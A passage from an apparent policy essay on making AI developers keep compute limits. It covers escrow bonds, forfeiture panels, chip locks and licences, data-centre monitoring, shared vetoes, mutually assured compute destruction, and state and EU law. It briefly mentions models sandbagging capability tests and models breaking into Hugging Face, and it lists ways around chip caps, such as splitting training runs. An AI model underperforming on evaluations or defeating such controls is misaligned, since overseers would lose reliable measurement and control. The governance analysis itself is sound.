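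Legal protection is a less familiar asset that a developer could stand to lose. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify frontier developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A certifier could make a compute or capability limit one of its conditions, so that a developer that broke the limit would lose its protection, though Ball does not present the proposal as a bond. The protection would become more valuable as the developer's business and legal exposure grew, so the size of the potential loss would need less adjustment over time.

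### Who decides on forfeiture

Neither Larch nor the person who would receive the money should decide whether Larch has broken its limit. Williamson points out that complex contracts always leave gaps and suggests knowledgeable arbitrators as one way to fill them. For an AI limit, a panel might include an evaluator, a former judge and an accountant, all with fixed pay and no other business with the developer.

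A large bond would also give Larch a reason to bribe the panel to overlook a breach, and a corrupt panel could extort money from Larch by threatening a false finding. The panel might need to post bonds of its own, as Becker and Stigler proposed for officials.

Even an honest panel can make mistakes. Let q be the chance that Larch loses its bond although it kept the limit. Larch then expects to lose qB by behaving well, and the smallest bond that makes it keep the limit becomes

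**B ≥ (G − pL)/(p − q)**

With the original figures, a 5 percent chance of wrongful forfeiture raises the smallest bond that would work from $35 billion to about $39 billion. An honest developer would then expect to lose almost $2 billion through the panel's mistakes. If the panel were as likely to punish a developer that complied as one that didn't, no bond, however large, would work.

Larch might therefore ask for a stricter standard of proof, such as agreement between two independent measurements. Suppose this cut the chance of wrongful forfeiture to 1 percent but lowered p to 0.4. The smallest bond would rise to $46 billion, while Larch's expected loss from mistakes would fall to about $0.5 billion. An honest company that can raise capital cheaply should prefer the stricter standard. Larch could also reduce the harm from mistakes if the agent froze the money until any appeal was decided,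 or if the forfeit grew with the size of the overrun.

The agreement also has to specify what happens if the panel cannot decide. Patell and Guest describe a precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council that another had seriously failed to comply, and sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China. A bond could work the same way, with an inspector's finding causing forfeiture unless the panel voted to stop it. The developer would then gain nothing by delaying the panel, but it would also lose the bond over a mistaken finding if the panel failed to act.

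### Who receives the money

If the money goes to a regulator or a rival, the recipient has a reason both to find breaches and to invent them. If the agent destroys it or gives it to an unconnected charity, nobody gains from a false finding, but nobody has a financial reason to look for real breaches. A sensible compromise would be to pay inspectors and whistleblowers a small share and send the rest to a cause unconnected with any of the parties.

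*Compensating Commitments* (Abramowicz and Ayers, 2010) suggests that people who make a commitment sell in advance the right to any money they forfeit. In its example, someone who wants to lose weight risks $10,000 and has a 40 percent chance of success. An investor would pay almost $6,000 for the right to collect the money if the person fails. The dieter still has $10,000 at stake, but the commitment costs much less on average.

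If investors thought Larch had a 10 percent chance of forfeiting its $35 billion, they might pay up to $3.5 billion for the right to the money. In another version, Larch would deposit $31.5 billion and investors would pay it $3.5 billion if it kept the limit. The difference to Larch between keeping and breaking the limit would still be $35 billion. In either arrangement, the price would also show the public how likely investors thought a breach was.

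Selling this right for an AI limit creates two dangers. A rival could buy it and then speed up its own research, hoping to tempt Larch into a breach. Larch could also buy the right back through an intermediary, after which it would lose nothing by a breach. The agreement would have to bar both and require every owner of the right to identify itself publicly.

Buying back the right is a form of the quiet renegotiation Schelling noticed in his example of a buyer's bet. Larch might also offer the recipient $5 billion to agree that no breach had occurred. If the recipient had only an even chance of winning after years of litigation, it might accept. The escrow instructions should therefore bind the agent even if Larch and the recipient both ask it to release the money. Any amendment could require public notice, a wait of several months and the consent of several independent holders. These rules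 would also stop the parties from quickly correcting a badly written limit, so the release clause would have to allow for foreseeable changes.

### What a costly signal can prove

OpenAI and Anthropic have lost research time to pauses, but Patell and Guest's work on promises between states gives a reason to doubt that this loss is evidence that they will keep later promises. Patell and Guest use "sunk cost" for a cost that a party incurs now, whatever it does later. A state that plans to dominate others has even more reason than a peaceful state to avoid an early war, so it will spend at least as much to look peaceful. Once spent, the money doesn't affect what the state prefers to do next. The same is true of "installment costs", which a party incurs later whatever it does.

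By the same reasoning, a developer that planned to race next year might gladly accept a two-week pause that delayed regulation. The pause would be a real sacrifice but weak evidence of how the developer would act next year.

A deposit in escrow belongs to another category, "reducible costs", which a party pays at the start and recovers by behaving well. In Patell and Guest's model, a state that would gain V from breaking its promise keeps it if the deposit m is at least V. The same condition applies to Larch's bond when punishment is certain and there are no other losses. A peaceful state and an aggressive one would both post the deposit and keep the promise, so the deposit doesn't reveal which is which. It only has to be large enough to deter the aggressive one. A large enough bond would also hold Larch to its promise if a more ambitious board took over.

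Patell and Guest call their escrow idea speculative and see three difficulties with it. The first is when to return the deposit, because a state could wait until it had its assets back and then attack. They suggest that the United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. The United States could use the chips remotely for as long as it liked, and the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach. A company could make such an arrangement more easily, since AI developers already rent chips in other companies' data centres. But those companies earn money from the developer and sometimes own part of it, so a host with no such ties would be more credible.

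The second difficulty is that the deposit might be too small to matter to a country that grew rich from AI. Suggested remedies include deposits that grow with the economy, or assets that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. A company could more easily deposit a growing number of its shares.

The third problem is that a powerful state could take its deposit back by force. This problem is smaller for Larch because a company has no army and has to obey courts, but it would return if Larch became powerful enough to ignore the courts.

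### Bonds and related proposals for AI

No frontier developer is known to have posted a bond against a compute or capability limit, and the closest proposals are mostly sketches. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses commitment devices for AI agents (systems that act on someone's behalf). Agents that ran AI companies could promise not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, as long as other agents did the same. The paper compares these devices to escrow services and to assurance contracts, under which nobody pays until enough people join. It does not set an amount, name an arbiter or explain how to detect a breach.

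Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020 as a way to share the benefits of AI. Under the clause, AI companies would promise to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether it would also make an AI race safer.

In this model, each firm has a level of capability and chooses how much of it to sacrifice for safety. The firm with the most capability left wins, and its level of safety is the probability that the world avoids disaster. "Enmity", e, measures how bad it is for a firm if a rival wins, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The leader's best level of safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability.

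The clause makes the winner give away a share τ of its profits. If d measures how much firms dislike losing the money to good causes, on the same scale as enmity, the leader's choice becomes

**safety = Δ/(λe), where λ = (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)**

With invented values of Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.8, safety (the probability of avoiding disaster) is 0.25. If firms pledge half their profits and d is 0.2, safety rises to 0.45. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41 despite the donation, because it gets nothing in a disaster and disaster is now less likely. The loser's rises from 0.05 to about 0.23.

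Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from signing the clause in many cases, especially when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to leave after learning how capable their rivals are. But in their version the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so it doesn't help a developer acting alone. The clause is also a promise to pay later, and they acknowledge the worry that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

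A single developer could still use a binding pledge to reduce its own gain from a breach. If Larch had to give away half of the $20 billion, G would fall to $10 billion and the smallest bond would fall from $35 billion to $15 billion. A pledge that covered only extraordinary profits might have no effect, because a breach could be well worth it even if profits stayed below that level.

Insurance can weaken a penalty, because the insurer pays part of it. Insurance is more useful if the insurer inspects the developer, charges more for dangerous conduct and cancels the policy after a breach. If the law required developers to carry insurance, losing coverage could also stop a developer from operating. But insurers are reluctant to cover catastrophic AI risks, and AI companies already cannot buy enough coverage for very large harms.

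A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. The institute argues that victims could almost never prove it, because a few companies keep the relevant design and safety decisions secret. Strict liability would make a developer more cautious about harm, but a developer that exceeded a compute limit without hurting anyone would owe nothing.

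Since the 1990s, insurers have used catastrophe bonds to get outside investors to cover losses from disasters such as hurricanes. The investors put money into escrow, usually for three to five years, and earn extra interest for the risk. If a disaster of a defined size occurs, they lose some or all of the money, which the insurer uses to pay claims.

Academics have designed an AI version. The developer would define the harmful event before selling the bond, outside auditors would assess its safety practices, and investors would demand more interest if its systems seemed dangerous or unpredictable. Victims could receive money quickly, but it would come from the investors' escrowed funds, and the developer would mainly face higher interest the next time it borrowed. Such a bond could help pay for an AI accident, but it is a poor substitute for a deposit of the developer's own money.

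### Coal mines and nuclear power stations

Other industries have much more experience with making companies set money aside. A 1977 American law requires coal companies to post a bond before they dig, large enough for the government to restore the land if the company doesn't. Regulators can return up to 60 percent once the company has refilled and reshaped the land, but they keep the last part for at least five years after replanting, or ten in dry regions.

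The law also let financially strong companies offer states a "self-bond", which was only a promise to pay. Self-bonding worked while coal was profitable. In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha Natural Resources that it no longer qualified and had 90 days to replace $411 million in self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August, before the deadline. Arch Coal filed in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April. Together the three companies had more than $2 billion in self-bonds.

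While the bankruptcy cases continued, Wyoming accepted a priority claim of $61 million against Alpha's $411 million and one of $75 million against Arch's $486 million, about 15% in each case. Insisting on full payment might have closed mines that provided jobs and taxes, and left the state to restore the land. Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with guarantees from outside companies when they left bankruptcy, but for more than a year the state had far less protection than the law seemed to promise.

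An AI developer's promise to pay a penalty out of future revenue would also be a self-bond. The holder would demand real money when the developer was losing its lead or running short of cash, and might then prefer a small settlement to ruining the company. This is a strong reason to require the deposit before the developer looks weak.

Nuclear operators have to save for dismantling their reactors, and most pay into trust funds that they cannot spend on anything else. This also protects the money from their other creditors, but it does not guarantee that there will be enough. In 2009, after the financial crisis, American regulators asked the owners of 18 nuclear power stations how they would make up shortfalls in their funds. When Vermont Yankee closed at the end of 2014, its owner estimated that dismantling it would cost $1.24 billion, and the fund held only a little more than half of that.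 The owner planned to let the fund grow for decades before finishing the work, but later sold the site to a company that promised to finish sooner.

These examples are better evidence about how to hold money than about how large an AI bond should be. Engineers can estimate what it costs to restore a mine or dismantle a reactor, and the bond only has to cover that cost. A developer's bond has to exceed what the developer could gain by breaking its limits, which nobody can calculate from past projects. The bonds for all coal mines in the United States also came to only about $10 billion in 2017, less than a third of the smallest bond in Larch's example.

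### When the prize is larger than any bond

The gain from reaching very powerful AI first might exceed the value of everything a developer owns. If Larch could deposit no more than $50 billion, and p were one half, the bond could not deter a breach worth more than $27.5 billion. Even if punishment were certain, the bond could not deter a breach worth more than $55 billion.

Raub gives another reason to expect small bonds. People seldom post very valuable hostages, partly because things can go wrong through no fault of their own. For example, employers who pay for training often ask workers who leave early to repay only part of the cost.

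Bonds therefore suit mild limits better than strict ones. In Gan's model of the race, secretly returning to full speed raises a developer's payoff by about 6 percent under a mild limit and by almost half under a very strict one. If Larch expected to earn $100 billion under either limit, those gains would be about $6 billion and $50 billion. With p at one half and other losses of $5 billion, the smallest sufficient bonds would be $7 billion and $95 billion. A large developer might raise $7 billion, but probably not $95 billion. For a strict limit, a bond could at most be one of several penalties, combined with measures that reduce the gain or make a breach physically difficult.

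### Whether courts would enforce it

Courts in the United States generally enforce an agreed payment if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, but not if its purpose is to punish. A widely used summary of American contract law applies the same principle to bonds and treats any amount above the actual loss as unenforceable. This is a serious problem for Larch, because the size of its bond is based on what Larch would gain by exceeding its compute limit. If Larch exceeded the limit and nobody could prove a loss, a court might order the agent to return all $35 billion.

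Some scholars defend the rule as protection against contrived breaches. In Williamson's account of their argument, courts refuse to enforce such clauses where the recipient may have provoked the breach, because provocation is expensive to detect and prove. He notes that other scholars have found this explanation unsatisfactory.

Lawyers could describe the payment differently, for example as the price of an option to exceed the limit. A court might accept that description, but it could also disregard it, and the promise would lose some of its moral force. English courts have been more flexible since a 2015 Supreme Court decision. They ask whether the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and preventing a dangerous training run would presumably count as one. The safest approach is a bond that a statute requires or expressly authorises, because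 the developer would then be less able to rely on the contract rule against penalties.

### Money after a catastrophe

A developer that expects either enormous success or disaster may not care much about losing money. If its model destroys the company, nobody can collect a fine, and if the model makes the company immensely rich, the fine may not matter.

Early forfeiture helps with the first problem. Suppose a breach has a 20 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe that leaves Larch with nothing. Larch's expected gain falls from $20 billion to $16 billion. If the agent would collect the bond only after the danger had passed, Larch would lose it in only 80 percent of the cases in which it would otherwise have been punished, and the smallest sufficient bond would still be $35 billion. If the agent could collect within weeks, Larch would lose the bond whether or not catastrophe followed,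 so $27 billion would be enough.

The penalty should depend on whether the developer crosses the limit, not on whether it causes harm. Insurance, catastrophe bonds and strict liability all apply only after harm occurs, so they are weakest against the disasters that a limit is meant to prevent. A bond tied to the limit can be forfeited while Larch's training run is still under way, if inspectors notice the breach in time. But it cannot deter managers who think finishing the run will make money irrelevant.

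## Technical locks on chips and data centres

A lock removes the means of exceeding a limit, so it can work even on managers who think finishing a training run will make money irrelevant. Patell and Guest call this kind of commitment foreclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends it where deterrence fails because people are either indifferent to punishment or powerful enough to resist it. A developer close to an enormous prize might be both indifferent and powerful.

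Real locks can fail, so gains and losses still matter. In the earlier example with a $20 billion gain, an even chance of punishment and $5 billion of other losses, Larch's bond had to be at least $35 billion. Suppose a lock would defeat nine attempts in ten, and that a failed attempt is as likely to bring punishment as a successful one. Larch's expected gain falls to $2 billion, which is less than the $2.5 billion it would expect to lose even without a bond. If the gain were $80 billion, the lock would reduce the required bond from $155 billion to $11 billion.

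AI companies are now building off-switches to stop misbehaving models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's staff must pause an agent's suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This kind of switch cannot hold OpenAI to a limit, because OpenAI controls it.

### A commitment that the owner cannot revoke

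The 2025 proposal puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles all data going in and out. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It can also blow microscopic fuses that disable the AI chip for good. A binding commitment would then work as follows:

1. The owner chooses a rule, such as no training run above 10²⁸ FLOP, and a fixed term.
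2. Until the term ends, the guarantee processor accepts no instruction to remove the rule, even from the owner.
3. The processor signs a statement of the rule and the term with a key that never leaves the device. Anyone can check the signature.
4. During training, each processor attaches a "receipt" to its results that records how many operations went into them. The processors add up the receipts across all the chips and block any step that would take the total past the limit.

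The developer can prove that a run stayed below the limit without revealing its code or even the exact total.

A lock on a chip can only enforce limits on what the processor can measure. It could require regular capability tests and stop training if the score passed a threshold, but nobody yet knows how to make such tests reliable against a model trained to do badly on them. The lock would therefore have to rely on compute limits, which constrain capability less as algorithms improve. A long lock period worsens this problem because nobody can correct a bad rule until the period ends. A sensible version would let the owner tighten the rule during that period but not loosen it.

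### Renewal before expiry

Under the proposal, developers would also promise to renew each commitment some time before it ends, to avoid a sudden lapse. For example, Larch might lock its chips for 18 months and promise to renew the lock whenever nine months remain.

| Date | Event | Time left on the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | The lock starts | 18 months |
| 1 October 2030 | Larch renews and adds nine months | 18 months |
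| 1 July 2031 | Larch fails to renew | 9 months |
| 1 April 2032 | The lock ends | None |

On 1 July 2031 everyone can see that Larch has not renewed, and its chips will follow the old rule for another nine months. That is more than enough time for a regulator that would need eight months to discover and stop an ordinary breach, because the failure to renew is already public. If holders need more warning, Larch can renew earlier, but it is then locked in for longer at a time.

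The chips do not enforce the promise to renew. Larch can break that promise, but only in public and well before it gains anything.

Two developers might each accept a lock only if the other did. Programming that condition into the chips is difficult, but they could take turns. The first would lock a tenth of its chips, the second would do the same, and so on. If the second stopped partway through, the first would have locked only one more tenth of its chips than the second had.

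### Licences that outsiders must renew

An operating licence lets an outsider decide whether chips keep working. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with valid authorisation. The licence has to expire because the chips' owner could block a shutdown command but could not produce a new licence without the issuer's key.

When bank supervisors put off closing a weak bank, the bank keeps operating, but if a regulator put off renewing a chip licence, the chips would stop working. A regulator that feared the consequences could still keep renewing the licence. Its threat to refuse is not very believable if refusal would cut off hospitals as well as a training run.

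A narrower licence would cover only large training runs. The chips could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that always allowed approved models to run. This would also limit the issuer's power over the owner, but officials could not easily withdraw approval from a model that later proved dangerous.

Licences could arrive sooner than tamper-proof enclosures. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that developers of the technology could have a version ready within a year, delivered to existing chips as a firmware update. They compared it to Intel's "On Demand" service, which activates processor features remotely. They rated the technology's resistance to tampering as low. Axios reported in September 2026 that versions of the technology existed but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

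### Caps built into chips

The simplest cap gives each chip a budget of operations and stops it when the budget runs out. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ in 30 days. A hundred thousand of them perform 2.6 × 10²⁶, which is more than the threshold in California's law. But they would use just as many operations if they spent the month serving customers, so a budget small enough to prevent the training run would also prevent the developer from using the chips to serve customers all month.

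A cap on each training run avoids this problem, but the chips must then keep track of their combined work. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could split one large run into smaller ones that each stay under the cap. A developer could also combine several permitted models into a more capable system, or continue training a model on chips without locks. A cautious regulator would therefore set the cap well below the level that concerned it.

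Another kind of cap limits how many chips can exchange data quickly, because large training runs have usually needed fast connections. This "fixed set" approach could be ready in under a year, but it is becoming less useful. Google DeepMind researchers have shown that distributed training can work about as well with a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need.

### Data centres fitted for inference only

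Chips without locks are the main gap in all these designs, and the stock of them is growing fast. The Carnegie Endowment estimates the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion in a single year. Equipment fitted to the building rather than the chip could cover existing chips.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an arrangement in which inspectors check random samples of network-tap records on isolated machines. These checks can distinguish inference from training and show whether the developer ran only approved models.

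Taps on a data centre's cables only detect a breach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* adds a gateway meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through those cables. If the gateway worked, a developer might still train a forbidden model but could not get it out of the building.

This technology is at an early stage. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that the technology's designers have mostly agreed on a minimum viable product. A demonstration gateway would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that monitoring equipment for data centres would take one to two years to get ready.

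Verification hardware might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia puts the total cost of AI infrastructure at $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt, so the verification hardware would cost $50 million to $600 million per gigawatt. A developer deciding whether to pause for six weeks might find that cheap.

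A developer could physically limit its training compute by making most of its data centres inference-only and leaving the rest for research. Kokotajlo suggests a rule that reserves 80 percent of compute for customers, and guesses that it would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 percent. However, AI agents that do research also run on inference, so the developer could run thousands of them in an inference-only data centre unless the rules also restricted its own use of the building.

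*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that optical taps would give governments physical access to almost everything people ask an AI. A developer could reduce this danger by encrypting the records and showing inspectors only a few samples, but customers would still have to trust whoever held the keys.

### Shared vetoes over large training runs

Locked chips could require signatures from several parties before a large run. The number of signatures required determines whether the system is more likely to approve a dangerous run or block a safe one. Suppose five parties hold keys, and each independently makes either mistake one time in ten.

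| Signatures needed | Chance of approving a dangerous run | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

If all five parties must sign, each has a veto, and a party with a grudge or a competing product can use it. Requiring only three signatures looks better in this example, but the advantage disappears if one government can pressure three of the parties.

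The parties also have to trust the hardware. In *Part III* of the series that includes the 2025 proposal, Aarne and Petrie (2025) worry about hidden weaknesses that a designer could exploit later. One solution is for two rival blocs to each build a guarantee processor, and for the device to lock if the two processors' outputs do not match. As an illustration, they suggest that this might raise the extra cost per chip from 5 percent to 10 percent.

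Under the proposal, inspectors would also test perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one. That is useful against a large secret project, but a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a model.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China would hold back AI software while continuing to build data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the plan's figures to calculate how much faster they could race if the deal collapsed. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before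 the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The plan therefore lets each country destroy the compute that the other has built since the deal began, using either or both of two methods. Each country's new chips could need regular coded messages from its rival to keep working. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad, where its rival could reach them without attacking that country's homeland. American data centres could go in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. Compute from before the deal would survive, so both countries would return to roughly their starting positions.

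The earlier idea of "mutual assured AI malfunction" does not require such an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. Plan A, by contrast, sets the targets in advance and is meant to keep their destruction bloodless.

Under Gan's formulas, a developer that lost the chips it had added during a two-year pause would again need 18 months, rather than 6.5, to finish the takeoff period if its chip stock then grew at the old rate.

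But the other country still has to choose to punish a breach. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages the attacker. Forethought points out that under Plan A the same fear discourages the country meant to do the punishing, because it would lose its own data centres too. China would also lose relative strength, falling from about half of America's compute to a tenth. Both sides might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could soon rebuild.

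Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the high cost was deliberate, because countries should destroy compute only to stop something even worse. He accepted that they might let a risky project go ahead if they thought it would probably turn out well. The threat is therefore weakest when a breach's danger is uncertain, as it probably would be in most cases. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect missiles, whereas the only sign of a dangerous AI project might be disagreement among experts. A country could also use the threat for unrelated purposes, especially if its economy depended less on AI than its rival's. Kokotajlo replied that the arrangement would still be better than the status quo, which may be true but doesn't make the threat more believable.

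Mutually assured compute destruction is a very large penalty, though its coded messages work like a lock. Forethought would prefer to stop building data centres and let software improve slowly, because neither side could produce new data centres overnight if the deal failed. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that spare compute could support safer, less efficient kinds of AI. A developer that pauses alone has the same choice, and could reduce the temptation to break its limit by ordering fewer chips.

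### How the designs compare

| Design | Readiness in late 2026 | Chips it would cover | Cost | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Probably years away in a tamper-proof form | Chips with a guarantee processor | Perhaps 5% per chip | Whoever controls the hardware design or its updates |
| Operating licence | Weak versions exist; hardened ones do not | Existing chips with suitable firmware, and new chips | Little hardware, but delays and administration | The issuer |
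| Cap on operations | As for binding commitments; limits on connections could come sooner | Chips with built-in counters, or clusters with restricted connections | Similar hardware, plus any useful work it blocks | Whoever sets the cap |
| Inference-only data centre | One to two years away | All chips in the building, including existing ones | 0.1–1% of a new data centre | Whoever can read the recorded traffic |
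| Shared veto | Needs secure licences or guarantee processors first | The same chips as those devices | Perhaps 10% per chip with two processors, plus delays | Any party with a veto |
| Mutually assured compute destruction | A proposal that no state has adopted | Compute built during the agreement | $50–60 billion per gigawatt destroyed, plus wider losses | The rival state or the host country |

Progress in AI may change these estimates in both directions. AI can help engineers design and check the hardware, but it can also search for ways to bypass it. The models that broke into Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws, which is a reason to doubt any claim that a new device is tamper-proof.

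### Locking a company

A government can send inspectors into a company's data centre, cut off its electricity or order it to hand over its chips, so it does not need to place the company's computers in another country, such as Mongolia. It does not need to destroy them either. Five gigawatts of new data centres would cost $250 to $300 billion to replace, and lenders and customers would fight to save them. A threat to transfer the chips to other users would be easier to believe than a threat to destroy them, because the rest of the economy would still benefit from them.

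Companies have less control over the supply of chips than states do. A state with its own factories could gradually escape a lock by making chips without one. Larch has to buy or rent its chips, so a government could require locks at the factory. But a lock applies to particular chips, and Larch could rent other chips from a company that had never accepted the limit. Larch would have to promise not to, and that promise would again depend on inspection and penalties.

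Unlike an ordinary company policy, a lock would still hold if Larch replaced its board or sold its data centres. The new managers could not release the chips before the term ended. The lock would also stop them from reacting to a rival. The cooperation Fudenberg and Koh describe depends on each firm being able to speed up if the other does, and a firm that has locked all its chips cannot threaten to do so.

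Evaluators with government backing may be enough to hold an American company to a mild limit. Hardware locks are therefore most useful for strict limits, where a company could gain more from a breach than it could pay in penalties.

### What happens when a lock expires

Whether a lock prevents a run depends on why people would have acted early. In the earlier example, Larch has a 12-month lead, and a run removes four months of it. If Larch's limit is due to end in month 10, a run could succeed in month 9 only because people expect it to. A lock that lasts until month 10 prevents this, because staff and rivals cannot make the limit fail sooner. Anyone who would have acted only because they feared an early collapse then has no reason to act.

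A lock cannot preserve a lead. If Larch locked its chips for 12 months, its lead would run out in month 12 even if nobody acted early. If staff left and rivals sped up in month 8, the lock would delay the limit's failure until month 12, but Larch would be four months behind by then.

A fixed expiry date also lets rivals prepare for it. They may speed up in the months before, and Larch may collect data and plan experiments for the day its chips unlock. Early renewal moves much of this activity to the renewal deadline, when the chips are still locked. Larch could also stagger the terms so that a tenth of its chips unlocked each month, which would leave no single day worth racing towards.

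Arms-control agreements have ended before achieving their purpose. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. If the lock ended before Larch finished its safety work, Larch could start using the chips it had accumulated during the pause.

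## Law, outside authority and the terms for relaxing a limit

In late 2026, when a lock was about to expire or a developer asked for its bond back, the developer itself nearly always decided whether the limit should end. Several kinds of outsider could sue a developer over a promise it had made, but most could claim only that it had misled people, not that it had trained too large a model.

### Who could sue a developer over its own limit

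An announcement is not usually a contract under American law, because nobody has given the company anything in return. Someone who reasonably relied on the announcement and was harmed as a result can sometimes recover under promissory estoppel. But a court would look for a definite promise, and a safety policy that the company reserves the right to change is probably not definite enough.

A business partner is in a better position to enforce the limit if its own contract with the developer includes it. A cloud company could rent chips to Larch on condition that no training run exceeds 10²⁸ FLOP, or a lender could demand its money back after a breach. But the two parties can agree to drop the term, as in Schelling's example of the bet, and a cloud company that earns more from larger runs has little reason to insist on it.

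Investors can sue over false statements that affected the price of their shares. If the statement was in the prospectus for a new share issue, they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But the statement must have been false when the company made it. If Larch sincerely promises a limit in January and changes its mind in June, its January statement was still true. The investors must also have lost money, and a breach might raise the share price. Shareholders may even press against restraint. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic reportedly can't cancel about 80 percent of the computing capacity it has agreed to buy over the coming decade.

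The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order first and collects large penalties only if the company then violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises. A developer's promise could become binding in the same way, but only after the developer has broken it once.

Company charters give some power to trustees. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust that could choose a majority of its directors, so the trustees could replace a board that abandoned a limit, but nobody outside can make them do so. OpenAI, by contrast, negotiated terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025. Under those terms, a safety committee of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI can stop the release of a model. The terms give the two officials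 some power over OpenAI but don't limit the size of its training runs.

In late 2026, federal agencies had no general power to stop a training run. A June executive order set up a voluntary review of new models 30 days before release, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to restrict its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal talks. Neither restriction was related to a limit that the developer had set for itself.

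### What California, New York and the European Union enforce

Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can fine a large developer for not following its published safety framework, as well as for making misleading statements about it. If Larch put its limit in the framework, breaching the limit would be illegal. But the law doesn't require the framework to contain such a limit, and Larch could remove it by publishing the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

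New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's law, applies from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to do so. Developers that sign the code agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they have set in advance. A developer that breaks the code will find it harder to show that it has obeyed the Act, though the breach is not itself an offence.

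| Law | Does it enforce the developer's own limit? | Can the developer change the limit alone? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if the limit is in the published framework | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Only indirectly, as part of the duty to reduce serious risks | Yes, but it must inform the EU's AI Office and still satisfy the Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

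The American fines are tiny compared with the gain from a breach. If a breach is worth $1.5 billion to Larch, even a guaranteed fine of $1 million would cancel less than 0.1 percent of that gain. The European fine could matter, since 3 percent of a $50 billion turnover is $1.5 billion. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, and a developer could argue that it doesn't apply to a model trained only for the developer's own research. The European law is therefore weakest against the kind of breach that a training limit is meant to prevent.

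### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The heads of the leading American AI companies made their most prominent joint promise at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of AMD attended but did not sign.

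Under the one-page accord, each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

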